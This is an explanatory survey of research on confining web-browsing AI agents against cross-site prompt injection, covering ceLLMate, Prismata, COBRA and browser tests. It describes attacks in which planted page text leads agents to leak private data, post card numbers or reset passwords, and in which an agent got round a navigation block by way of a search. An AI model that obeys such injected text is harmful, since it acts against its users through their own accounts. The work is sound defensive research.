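# Confining web agents against cross-site prompt injection: what the published defences claim and how they are tested

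## How text on a web page can take over a browsing agent

A web agent is an AI system that operates a browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites to make the booking or purchase the user asked for. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini in Chrome all include one. Web agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which someone adds text to content an AI system reads, intending the system to treat that text as an instruction. The text can be in a product review, a comment or an advertisement, and an agent that follows it acts through the user's own accounts. Since late 2025, several research groups have proposed containing the damage through confinement, which means enforcing limits outside the agent's model on what the agent can see, do or send.

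### The agent loop and the user's session

A web agent combines a large language model with a runtime, a program that drives the browser. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for confining such agents, describes how they work in a loop. The runtime captures the current tab as a screenshot, as the page tree (the nested elements that make up the page, also called the DOM), or as both. It then queries the model, which picks the next action from a fixed list, such as click, scroll or navigate, and supplies its argument, such as a web address or the number of an element on the page. The runtime carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

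The model receives everything on the page, whoever wrote it. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in comments, reviews and advertisements and tested them on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They report success rates of 80 to 100 percent across their attack goals. The attacker only needed to be able to post on a public website.

The harm an injection can do depends on which browser the agent controls. Some agents run as extensions inside the user's everyday browser, where Shapira and colleagues found that they inherit its open tabs and active sessions. Others start a clean browser on the user's machine or run in a remote sandbox. These agents start without any logins, but the user may supply one during the task, and some remote agents keep it for later. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes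 an agent with high access, which clicks and types inside the user's own browser with the same context and data as the user.

A website recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to its requests. The browser attaches the same cookie when the agent does the clicking, so the site can't easily tell the agent from the user. The agent can therefore do anything the logged-in session allows, whether or not the task requires it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Meng and colleagues illustrate the danger with a real attack on Operator. A user asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The repository was public, so an attacker could write the issue's text. That text led the agent to fetch the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to a domain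 the attacker controlled.

Even a careful model can be taken over, because it receives the user's task and the stranger's text in one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers use role tags to label one part as the user's words and another as the output of a tool, such as a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that injections work because models misperceive these roles and take low-privilege text for the words of someone with higher privilege. In the paper's experiments, this confusion predicted which injections succeeded. The paper also cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers, who know the defence and shape the attack to it, came close to 100 percent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

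The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees about the cause. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) warns developers against treating a model's response as if a robust boundary separated their own instructions from untrusted content. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

### Alice's bow tie

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), another confinement proposal, gives an example that is useful for comparing defences. Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie on shopping.com. The site is legitimate, but its pages combine the developer's menus and purchase buttons with customers' reviews and advertisers' sponsored placements. Eve has posted a review of the bow tie that contains an instruction to reply to the review with Alice's credit card details. In a second version, the instruction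 is to reset Alice's password.

Alice's task makes the attack hard to avoid. The agent must read reviews to find the best-reviewed product, so hiding all of them would stop it from doing the task. Eve doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent is logged in as Alice and can use the reply box and account settings page that the shop offers every customer.

### Origins, and two attacks called "cross-site"

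Browsers separate content by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address, such as https, shopping.com and 443. The same-origin policy, which a University of Washington news release dates to 1995, stops a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. A dubious page open in one tab therefore cannot read a bank account open in the next. The policy also applies within a single page. Many pages embed others in frames, especially for advertisements, and a frame and the page around it cannot read each other if they come from different origins.

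Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the classic way to bypass this arrangement. An attacker gets a script into a page on a legitimate site such as shopping.com, say through a review form that fails to filter code, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Because the script comes from shopping.com, the browser gives it shopping.com's rights. Developers learned to strip code from user submissions, declare which scripts a page may run, and confine advertisements to sandboxed frames.

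Villa and Tan call the agent's version of the attack cross-site prompting (XSP). Third-party content on a benign site, such as Eve's review, injects a prompt that uses the site's own features against the user. The old remedies do not work here because her payload is ordinary language. A filter can guarantee that a review contains no executable code, but it has no comparable test for whether a sentence will act as an instruction. The sandboxed frame also fails once the agent copies the advertisement's text into the same prompt as everything else.

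People also use "cross-site" for another problem, the cross-origin flow, in which an agent reads data on one origin and writes or sends it to another. This carries information across the boundary set by the same-origin policy. The attack on Operator worked this way: an injection on GitHub led the agent to take data from Hacker News and send it to the attacker's domain.

The security firm Trail of Bits produced both problems in unnamed real products and described them in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The same-site case began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and passed them to the attacker. The attacker could receive them at an outside address, or through Instagram's own chat if the agent had a tool for using the page.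 In the cross-site case, an injected instruction on one site made the agent fetch data from another service where the user was logged in. The firm compares this with cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site that trusts the user's cookie.

A defence against attacks that move between sites may not stop attacks within a single site, and vice versa. Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents, in which the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list has one origin, the browser allows requests only to that origin, and if it has several, the browser blocks all requests. This would stop the attack that sends the agent from GitHub to Hacker News to the attacker. It would not protect Alice, whose agent has read only shopping.com and can still send requests there, including a public reply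 that contains her card number. Conversely, a filter that decides which buttons on a page suit Alice's task can disable the reply box without recording whether the text her agent types into a permitted form came from her bank.

### The University of Washington's test of seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven commercial agentic browsers preserve the same-origin policy. They ran the tests at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They built small web pages on two domains and gave each page its own fact about which animals a fictional person likes. For example, an outer page mentioned cats, and a frame embedded in it mentioned horses. If the agent's answer about the outer page included horses, the agent had read the frame. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and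 they repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats.

The table gives the results from Roesner and Kohlbrenner that matter most for moving data between origins. Atlas appears twice because its Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages, is optional.

| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Types into a page when the page's text says so |
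| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | with permission | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes, in Auto Browse mode | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
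| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords | no |

An attacker can get around the policy if the agent can both read content from another origin and put text where the attacker can collect it. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet can do both. Copilot reads other tabs freely but could not type into a page, so an attacker could not extract stolen text that way. Firefox has the most cautious design. Its agent receives information about a page only when the user presses a summary button, and the resulting prompt leaves out embedded frames.

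All the agents saw pages as the logged-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome even read text in a password field that the screen showed as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, could also run its own JavaScript inside a page, including in frames from other origins.

The researchers carried out the full attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. They asked the agent to summarise a page that embedded a frame from a different origin. Text on the outer page made the agent include the frame's content in its summary and enter the summary on the outer page, which sent it to the attacker's server. They also got the embedded frame to steal content from the outer page. This reverse attack is more worrying in practice because many pages with private data embed advertisements, whereas sites with private data mostly refuse to load inside another site's page, or the browser withholds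 the login cookie when they do.

In the other three browsers, the study found the preconditions for an attack but no working attack. Gemini, Claude and Comet declined to follow the instructions on the test page, and the researchers did not try more sophisticated ones. The basic test was also an odd injection, because the user's own prompt told the agent to do whatever the page specified. The study therefore demonstrates one theft, on the researchers' own test pages, and reports no success rates. It does show that these four products rely on the model to refuse instructions that would give a stranger's page access to the bank's data, whereas an ordinary browser blocks that access with a rule in its own code.

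Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe two further risks. The first is that an injected instruction could make the agent act on another site rather than read from it, for example by filling in and submitting a form there. They showed a harmless form of this on Claude for Chrome, with the user confirming the step. The second can arise without an injection, because several agents keep a memory of past chats that mixes facts from different origins. A false phone number from a phishing page might later resurface as the bank's.

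OpenAI declined the researchers' report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, while Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. These products change quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the experiments, and Google has described a plan to limit Chrome's agent to origins related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which origins are related.

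### Agents and site isolation

Browsers back up the same-origin policy with site isolation, which gives each site its own renderer process, the part of the browser that draws pages and runs their scripts, so that an attacker who takes over one renderer through a software bug still cannot reach the others. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines how agents affect this barrier in two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven browser extensions.

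The products sensibly separate the privileged background process, which takes the user's prompts and talks to the language model, from the renderers that handle untrusted pages. The two sides exchange messages because the agent needs page content to work. Lee and colleagues found that the privileged process accepted those messages without checking where they came from. An attacker who controls one renderer can therefore forge a message that looks like a task typed by the user, or request the agent's stored data. The forged-task attack worked on eight of the nine products. It failed on WebPilot because that product can do little beyond summarising pages. The data attack worked on all nine and exposed chat histories, email addresses and the keys to the user's model account, among other data.

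These attacks require more of the attacker than Eve's review does. They start from a memory bug that gives control of a renderer, and the researchers demonstrated them on an older version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, with known flaws. The agent still makes the attack easier, because in an ordinary browser the attacker would need another bug to escape the renderer's sandbox. A better model would not help, since the forged task arrives as a genuine request from the user and contains nothing suspicious. Lee and colleagues propose an ordinary engineering fix, which is that the background process should check the origin of each message. The browser records that origin where a compromised renderer cannot alter it. When BrowserOS later moved its prompt handling to a small server on the user's machine, the researchers found that a plain web page could forge requests to that server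 without a memory bug.

### Defences in the model and around it

A model-level defence trains the model to resist injected instructions or uses a separate classifier to detect them. Confinement is based on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. It applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent buying a bow tie should not have access to the password settings, whatever it has read.

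Lee and colleagues tested a combination of the two on BrowserOS and an extension called Nanobrowser. Both use a planner, which sets the next subtask, and a navigator, which chooses the clicks. The researchers stopped page content from reaching the planner and added a second model to check each of the navigator's actions against the plan and the user's request. Injected page text had succeeded in 89 percent of runs on BrowserOS and 52 percent on Nanobrowser, but it never succeeded with the defence in place. On BrowserOS, cutting off the planner stopped 85 of 100 blocked attempts and the checking model stopped the other 15. Nanobrowser already kept page content from its planner, so its whole improvement came from the checking model. With the defence, BrowserOS completed 14 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 20 percent, while Nanobrowser completed about as many as before. The injections were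 simple, each aimed at a single page visit, and the researchers adapted them to the browsers' existing protections but not to the new defence.

Agents that work through named tools can be confined by rules that check each tool call. A "send email" call, for example, specifies a recipient, a subject and a body, and a rule can allow or refuse the call based on these. Web agents are harder to confine this way because an action such as clicking on element 101 may complete Alice's purchase, post a reply to Eve or open an advertisement, depending on what the site has put there. Meng and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the rule a person would want and the action the software can observe. In a preliminary experiment, they barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it reached the site by running a web search and clicking on the result.

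Villa and Tan add that the gap is hard to close safely on a page with several authors. To work out what a button does, a defence has to use the structure and text around it, and Eve may have written some of that text. If the defence uses a model for this, she can try to mislead that model too. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.

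## Filtering the requests the browser sends

Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate avoids the ambiguity of clicks by checking actions one step later, when the browser contacts the website. Clicking "Place order" has no effect at the shop until the browser sends the shop's server a request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange messages. Each request has a method (usually GET to fetch data or POST to submit it), an address and often a body containing the submitted data.

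Meng and colleagues argue that requests, unlike clicks, have a stable meaning. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, a POST request to a particular settings address adds an SSH key, a credential that gives access to the user's code. The request is the same whether the agent found the form through a menu, a link in a comment or a search engine. A filter on requests could have stopped the agent that reached Hacker News through a web search, because the browser has to contact Hacker News however the agent gets there.

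The argument holds only if every action with an effect produces a request the filter can read. Purchases and account changes mostly produce such requests, but some sites also exchange data over WebSockets, a channel for live updates that ceLLMate does not cover.

### From the sitemap to the filter

A request address often means little to anyone but the site's developers, so ceLLMate needs a list, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap, to explain what requests do. Each entry describes how to recognise a request by its method, address pattern and body, and gives the action a name and a plain-language description. An entry can also specify a value that matters for security, such as an order total, and where to find it. The site's developers would publish the sitemap at a fixed address on their own domain, much as they do with ordinary sitemaps for search engines.

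The researchers wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's project operations. This was fairly easy because GitLab's code is open and contains a table of routes, which links each address to the function that handles it.

The developers, or a trusted third party such as a company's system administrators, then write policies using the named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. Where several policies cover the same action, it must be possible to rank them by how much they permit, so that there is a definite least permissive policy that still allows the task.

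When the user enters a task, a language model chooses among these ready-made policies. It first identifies the websites named in the task. Then, for each site, it reads the task and the policy descriptions, picks the smallest set of policies sufficient for the task, and fills in any values, such as a spending limit. It is given no web pages at this stage, so a planted review cannot influence the choice. If the task names no site, ceLLMate grants no permissions, so "purchase a coffee maker" fails but "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" works.

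The user sees the chosen policies in a dialog box and can change them before approving. The permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. A Chrome extension intercepts each request from the agent's browser session, looks it up in a table built from the approved policies, and allows it, blocks it or checks the condition.

Meng and colleagues chose an extension because people can install one in an existing browser. Building the filter into the browser would give stronger protection but require the vendor's help or a customised browser. A filter on the computer's network connection would also be hard to bypass, but it might interfere with the user's other traffic. The extension only works as intended if no other extension tampers with the same requests.

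### A 50-dollar limit on Amazon

Meng and colleagues use an example task to show how the parts work together: the user asks the agent to view the Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. The table traces three requests from their partial Amazon sitemap.

| Request | Action in the sitemap | Policy that covers it | Outcome for this task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | View the shopping cart | Goes through |
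| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Update the shopping cart | Blocked, since the task does not need this policy |
| POST the final order | PlaceOrder | Purchase up to a maximum amount | Goes through if the total is at most 50 dollars |

The extension also needs a developer-supplied list of other domains that the page may contact, because Amazon's pages load images and advertisements from elsewhere. The policy differs slightly from the task because it allows totals less than or equal to the maximum, so a cart of exactly 50 dollars would pass although the user asked for less than 50.

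The spending limit is harder to enforce than the other two rules because the order request doesn't include the total. The extension instead uses the sitemap to find the element of the checkout page that displays the total. A small script watches that element and stores its latest value, since the browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order. The stored value can be out of date if the agent raises a quantity and orders before the page recalculates. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button while the page recalculates. For other sites, the researchers added a program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes.

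The stable meaning of a request therefore covers what kind of action it is, but not always the details a user cares about. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in COBRA, a defence that reuses ceLLMate's request filter. In COBRA, a model reads the price from the screen, where an advertisement or review could display a similar-looking one. Zingrillo and colleagues accept that they cannot reliably enforce a price limit in such cases.

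ceLLMate avoids that confusion by having the developer point to the right element, but the pointer can break. In the Amazon example it selects the fourth line of the order summary, which might no longer be the total if Amazon added a line above it. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers attach a permanent label to the element instead. The extension also has to trust that nobody has altered the page. A hijacked agent that can run its own JavaScript inside pages, as Claude for Chrome could, might in principle rewrite the total before the extension read it.

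Even with a correct total for each order, an agent can overspend if the extension checks orders separately. Under a 50-dollar limit, it could place two orders of 49 dollars each, and both would pass. ceLLMate therefore has an optional counter that records how many matching requests the browser has sent and passes that number to the policy, which can then allow only one checkout of a cart under 50 dollars.

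### Alice's order and the limits of the threat model

Alice's task was to order the best-reviewed bow tie on shopping.com. Suppose the shop has published a sitemap with separate entries for reading reviews, replying to them, placing orders and changing a password. The model should select policies for viewing products and reviews, filling the cart and placing the order. Eve's review still reaches the agent and may fool it into opening the reply box, typing in Alice's card number and clicking the button to post it. The extension would recognise the request as a reply to a review, find no approved policy for it, and block it. It would block the password reset in the same way.

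But if Alice also asks the agent to reply to a customer's review, ceLLMate allows replies without checking their content, so a reply containing her card number would go through.

Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can write content on a trusted site, such as a product review or a GitHub issue, and who can run other websites that the user might visit by mistake. The attacker can use any injection technique. They treat the browser, the user's prompt, the sitemap and the policies as trusted, and ceLLMate asks the user to confirm how it has interpreted the prompt. They also assume that the agent works only inside web pages and cannot change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools.

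The attack on Operator fits these assumptions. The user's task named only GitHub, so ceLLMate would block the requests to Hacker News and to the attacker's domain.

The protection is weaker when the task itself involves two sites. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a shopping list in Gmail and adds the items to an Amazon cart. The agent can access both sites, and ceLLMate checks only whether the policy permits each request. It does not track data flow, so it has no record of whether something the agent sends to Amazon came from the shopping list or from a private email.

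A user may also send the agent to a site that the attacker runs. ceLLMate would allow that site because the user asked for it, but would still block the agent from going to the user's email account. But the agent could send the attacker any private information it had already read, unless a policy forbade the request or the model refused.

### How accurately models choose the policies

The sitemap and the filter follow fixed rules, but a language model decides which permissions a task needs. To test this step, Meng and colleagues adapted tasks from WebBench, an existing collection for web agents. Many were vague, so the researchers added details such as a particular product or a price limit. They also wrote the policies, and two of them independently labelled the smallest correct set for each task, then settled their disagreements. The table shows how many tasks each model got right. The last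 two rows cover tasks in which the model also had to extract values such as a price or quantity.

| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies, retail | 149 | 144 | 145 | 148 |
| Policies, travel | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Policies, version control | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Policies and values, retail | 32 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| Policies and values, travel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

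Every model chose the right policies for more than 94 percent of the tasks in each category. Scores were lower when the model also had to find the values, falling to 81 percent for Gemini on the retail tasks, though with only 32 tasks each mistake lowers the score by about three percentage points. A common mistake was to miss a value that the user had implied. For example, when the task was to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, models often left out the initial quantity of one.

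In a separate test, the models had to identify the websites in a task, and they scored between 93 and 100 percent. When the task named no site, they sometimes guessed one from a brand name, such as sony.com for a question about a Sony television. GPT-5.1 also missed the site in 14 of 205 tasks that named exactly one.

Meng and colleagues describe three kinds of error in choosing policies:

- Object confusion: the model mixes up two things on the site. Asked to add a sofa under 300 dollars to a John Lewis wishlist, one model chose the policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy mentioned a price limit.
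- Over-permissiveness: the model grants more than the task needs. If the description of a policy for creating a GitHub repository doesn't mention that it covers optional settings, the model may add other policies for them.
- Over-restrictiveness: the model leaves out a policy that the task needs. Asked to create a board on the clothing site Shein and then rename it, one model allowed the creation but not the renaming.

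A missing policy makes the agent fail at part of the task, whereas an extra one allows requests that an injected instruction could exploit. Object confusion can have both effects, as in the John Lewis example, where the agent could not use the wishlist but could fill the cart. The paper does not count the errors by type, so the accuracy figures do not show how often they would weaken security.

The scores are probably also somewhat higher than they would be in real use, because the tasks were clearer than many that real users would type, and the policies came from the researchers rather than from hundreds of different websites. The approval step gives users a chance to catch mistakes, but the evaluation did not test whether they would notice an unnecessary permission in the list. In a case study on two GitLab tasks, ceLLMate's own selection step chose the right site and policies, and the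 filter then blocked all 12 of the researchers' scripted attacks.

### Will websites write the sitemaps?

This depends on websites publishing sitemaps and keeping them up to date. Meng and colleagues think they will, because developers know their own sites, want to protect their users and already maintain similar files. The closest precedent they cite is Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends with its pages to limit which scripts and other content the browser may load. CSP can stop many cross-site scripting attacks. Like an agent sitemap, it relies on each site to describe its own legitimate behaviour and on the browser to enforce that description.

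Websites have been slow to adopt Content Security Policy (CSP). *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites an early study that found only 815 of the million most popular sites enforced it. The paper also cites a later study that followed 10,000 highly ranked sites from 2012 to 2018 and found that 56 percent never moved beyond report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything.

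Adoption has grown since then. According to the *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, 21.9 percent of sites used CSP in 2025, up from 18.5 percent the year before. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) found it on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to his crawler, or about 21 percent. That is more than double his 2022 count. Helme runs a service that helps sites monitor their policies, but his figure is close to HTTP Archive's.

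Many of these policies do little against injected scripts. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) treats a policy as misconfigured if its rule for scripts is missing or too loose. A wildcard allows scripts from any source. The setting "unsafe-inline" generally allows scripts written directly into the page, which may include an attacker's, and "unsafe-eval" lets the page run text as code.

HTTP Archive found "unsafe-inline" in 92 percent of the script rules it examined and "unsafe-eval" in 77 percent. Helme's figures are lower, at 46.8 and 41.9 percent, probably because he counted all policies, including the many that set no script rule. Sites often use CSP for simpler purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections or preventing other sites from embedding their pages. The figures overstate the problem a little, since browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy includes certain stricter settings.

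Part of the difficulty is that a website does not control everything on its pages. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 86 percent of sites could not use CSP without "unsafe-inline", because JavaScript on their pages added small inline scripts. Sitemaps should be less affected, since they mainly describe requests to the site's own server, but the list of outside domains still has to include every payment service or image host that the page needs. A sitemap is also safer to experiment with, because a mistake affects only people using an agent with ceLLMate, whereas a mistake in CSP can break the page for every visitor.

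The averages may underestimate adoption on the sites where agents do most of their work, since both HTTP Archive and Helme found that popular sites are more likely to use CSP. Service providers can also greatly increase adoption. Nearly 96 percent of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder have CSP because the builder supplies it. A company that runs thousands of online shops on the same software could similarly publish one sitemap for their shared checkout. Meng and colleagues suggest sitemap generators for popular web development frameworks, whose sites often share a structure.

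Sites have been slower to adopt files that benefit them less directly. Helme found a valid security.txt, a short file that tells researchers where to report a vulnerability, on only 9,927 sites, about 1 percent of those that answered. A security.txt file is far easier to write than a list of every security-relevant request.

Sites can also give agents instructions in several formats. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, which states what agents may click or submit, how fast they may work and when a person must confirm. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes agents.txt, which covers who may access the site, how much they may read and whether they need a licence. Both mainly help a site manage its automated visitors, and a site could adopt either without stating which request changes a password.

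### What happens without a complete sitemap

Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much protection depends on the sitemap. They ran COBRA on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents, using ceLLMate's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit. Of the attacks that a request filter could in principle detect, five sent the agent to another domain and 14 misused a different function of the same site. Without sitemaps, COBRA could only restrict which domains the agent contacted, so it blocked the five but none of the 14. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. Ilia Shumailov is an author on both teams, and researchers rather than the sites provided the sitemaps, so the test shows how much good sitemaps help but not how likely they are to exist.

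Zingrillo and colleagues observe that websites rarely publish such files. Some owners may not want to, because they earn money from advertisements shown to human visitors or would rather not expose their sites' operations to agents. The researchers therefore built MESA, a program that explores a site and drafts a sitemap for people to review. Before human correction, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks in another. A third party could maintain such drafts, as volunteers maintain ad blockers' filter lists, but someone would have to check them whenever a site changed.

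MESA's results measure whether a draft lists what the user needs. For ceLLMate, listing what an attacker might use matters just as much. Meng and colleagues write that ceLLMate falls back to the status quo when a sitemap is incomplete or incorrect. If shopping.com's sitemap omitted its password reset, Alice would have no more protection against that attack than she has today. They consider this acceptable because the sitemap adds no new danger and the developers can correct it. COBRA treats an approved sitemap as a complete list and blocks any request that is not on it, so a missing entry makes the agent fail at a legitimate task instead of letting Eve's attack through.

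Other researchers do not depend on websites at all. Villa, Tan and colleagues, who designed Prismata, object that building a sitemap by hand for every site does not scale. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) uses information the browser already has about each page because, he says, adoption of CSP has been slow and incomplete.

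## Limiting what the agent sees and can click on a page

Villa, Ozdarendeli, Tan and Popa designed Prismata to work on a web page without a sitemap or any other help from the site. It sits between the browser and the agent. Each time the browser captures a page, Prismata decides for every element whether the agent may use it, may only read it, or should not receive it.

Prismata works element by element because a rule for all of shopping.com would treat the shop's purchase button and Eve's review alike. Kenneth Biba made a similar point about computer files in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report that inspired Prismata's labelling method. He wrote that a mechanism that controls access only to whole files cannot enforce a policy that distinguishes between parts of a file.

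Cross-site prompting usually needs both a place on the page for the injected text and a feature that carries out the attacker's goal. Prismata tries to take away both by removing the third-party content and disabling the controls that the task doesn't need. Alice's task requires the reviews, so Eve's text stays on the page and the protection depends mainly on disabling controls.

Villa and colleagues assume that an attacker can put text into anything third parties supply, including reviews, marketplace listings, advertisements and embedded social media posts. The attacker may have worked out the agent's task through web tracking, and may revise the text over several rounds to mislead the language models that Prismata uses for labelling. Villa and colleagues allow for the possibility that these models will be misled, but they assume that the site is honest and has the usual protections against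 cross-site scripting, so an attacker's scripts run only inside sandboxed frames. Prismata isn't designed to stop instructions hidden in images, or fake reviews that only steer the agent towards a particular product.

### The action gate

Every button, link or form field has a chain of ancestors in the page tree, leading from the root down to the element itself. Villa and colleagues call this chain the critical path. A much simplified version of the bow-tie page could look like this:

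```
page
├─ header
│  └─ account menu
│     └─ "Reset password" button
├─ product panel
│  └─ "Add to cart" button
├─ sponsored box
│  └─ link to another bow tie
└─ section with the class name "customer-reviews"
   └─ review card
      ├─ text of Eve's review
      ├─ "Reply" button
      └─ profile box, labelled with Eve's display name
         └─ "Send message" button
```

The critical path to the "Reply" button runs through the reviews section and the review card. It doesn't include the text of Eve's review, which appears next to the button on the screen, because the text is a sibling of the button and not an ancestor.

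Prismata's first component, the action gate, uses this property. For each interactive element, a language model receives only the user's task, the element's text and its critical path, and classifies the element as inside or outside the scope of the task. For "Reset password", the model receives the header, the account menu and the button, and judges whether an agent ordering a bow tie needs the button. Nothing Eve writes in her review changes that input.

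The gate is more vulnerable when the path itself contains third-party text. For example, the box around "Send message" includes Eve's chosen display name, where she could put an instruction. A second component, Biba parsing, handles such paths by identifying who supplied each part of the page.

### Biba's integrity rules

Biba wrote for a US Air Force project whose existing security rules were mainly meant to keep secrets from people without clearance. He was concerned that unreliable data or programs might corrupt important ones, a danger he called sabotage. His MITRE report gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs should be able to read it, but few should be able to change it, because logistics in a national emergency depend on it.

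Biba therefore proposed giving every program and every file an integrity level, in addition to its level of secrecy. He described several policies based on these levels, and the best known is the strict integrity policy. It allows a program *s* to access a file *o* under these conditions:

- To read the file: level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*)
- To change the file: level(*o*) ≤ level(*s*)

Security researchers summarise the two conditions as "no read down, no write up". If a program reads file A and then writes to file B, A must rank at least as high as the program, and the program at least as high as B, so B cannot rank above A. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length, so information never travels from a less trusted file to a more trusted one.

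Another of the report's policies, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted file it has read. Biba found this awkward in practice because a program could lose the right to change files it needed and regain it only by restarting.

Neither policy would let Alice's agent read Eve's review and then place an order. The strict policy would stop an agent trusted to place orders from reading the review, and the low-water-mark policy would stop it from ordering after it had read the review. Villa and colleagues instead apply Biba's ideas to the process that labels the page. The agent is still allowed to read a customer's review and then click the shop's purchase button, so Biba's proof does not cover what the agent does after reading.

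### Labelling the page from the top down

The labeller is also a language model. It starts at the root of the page tree and moves down one layer at a time. For each element, it receives the element and its ancestors, while Prismata hides the element's children and siblings. It labels the content as coming from the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external source such as an advertiser. Prismata fixes this provenance label before revealing the next layer, and an element can never have a more trusted label than its parent.

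On the bow-tie page, the class name "customer-reviews" indicates to the labeller that users' content follows. Prismata then gives everything below it the same label without showing any of it to the labeller, so Eve's display name cannot affect the label. Prismata also sets a permission for each third-party region, removing the region if the task doesn't need it and otherwise making it read-only.

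Biba's rules use integrity levels that someone outside the system has already assigned, and, as the MITRE report acknowledges, the guarantee holds only if those levels are right. Prismata's labelling works less neatly because it has to read an element to decide how far to trust it. If nothing above Eve's display name identifies the region as user content, the name itself may be the labeller's first evidence of her involvement.

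Warning cues are common because developers have other reasons to provide them. Accessibility standards encourage clear headings and labels, many development methods produce descriptive class names, and search engines reward pages with a clear structure. Villa and colleagues count headings such as "Reviews" among the cues. However, a heading is often a sibling of the content beneath it, and they don't explain how a labeller that cannot see siblings would receive the heading. They accept that showing the labeller more of the page might make it more accurate, but this would also give attackers more opportunities to mislead it.

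### Applying the permissions

A separate policy model receives the user's task but no page content. It determines which kinds of content the task requires, so that Prismata can remove the rest completely. Cancelling a subscription, for example, should require only the developer's content. Ordering the best-reviewed bow tie also requires content from users, but probably not from advertisers.

Ordinary code then enforces the decisions. Prismata uses BrowserGym, a research framework that controls a Chromium browser and gives each page element an identifier. The agent receives a text version of the page and must supply an element's identifier to click on it or type into it. Prismata leaves removed content out of this text and takes away or disables the identifiers of read-only elements. When the agent chooses an action, the code checks the identifier again and rejects the action if the element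 lacks the necessary permission.

This last check does not use a language model, so persuasive text cannot change its outcome. Prismata repeats the process after every action. If the live page changes in between, the agent has no usable identifier for the new content until Prismata processes the next capture.

The gate and the labeller may assign different permissions to the same element *e*. Prismata uses the more restrictive one, which Villa and colleagues write as:

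cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_Biba(*e*, task))

"Cap" stands for capability, meaning what the agent may do with an element. The table shows the rule applied to the simplified bow-tie page, assuming the models classify every element correctly.

| Element | Action gate | Labelling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Add to cart" | Within the task | Developer, no restriction | Agent can use it |
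| "Reset password" | Outside the task | Developer, no restriction | Disabled |
| Link in the sponsored box | May seem relevant | External, removed | Removed |
| Text of Eve's review | Does not apply | User, read-only | Agent can read it |
| "Reply" | Outside the task | User, read-only | Disabled |

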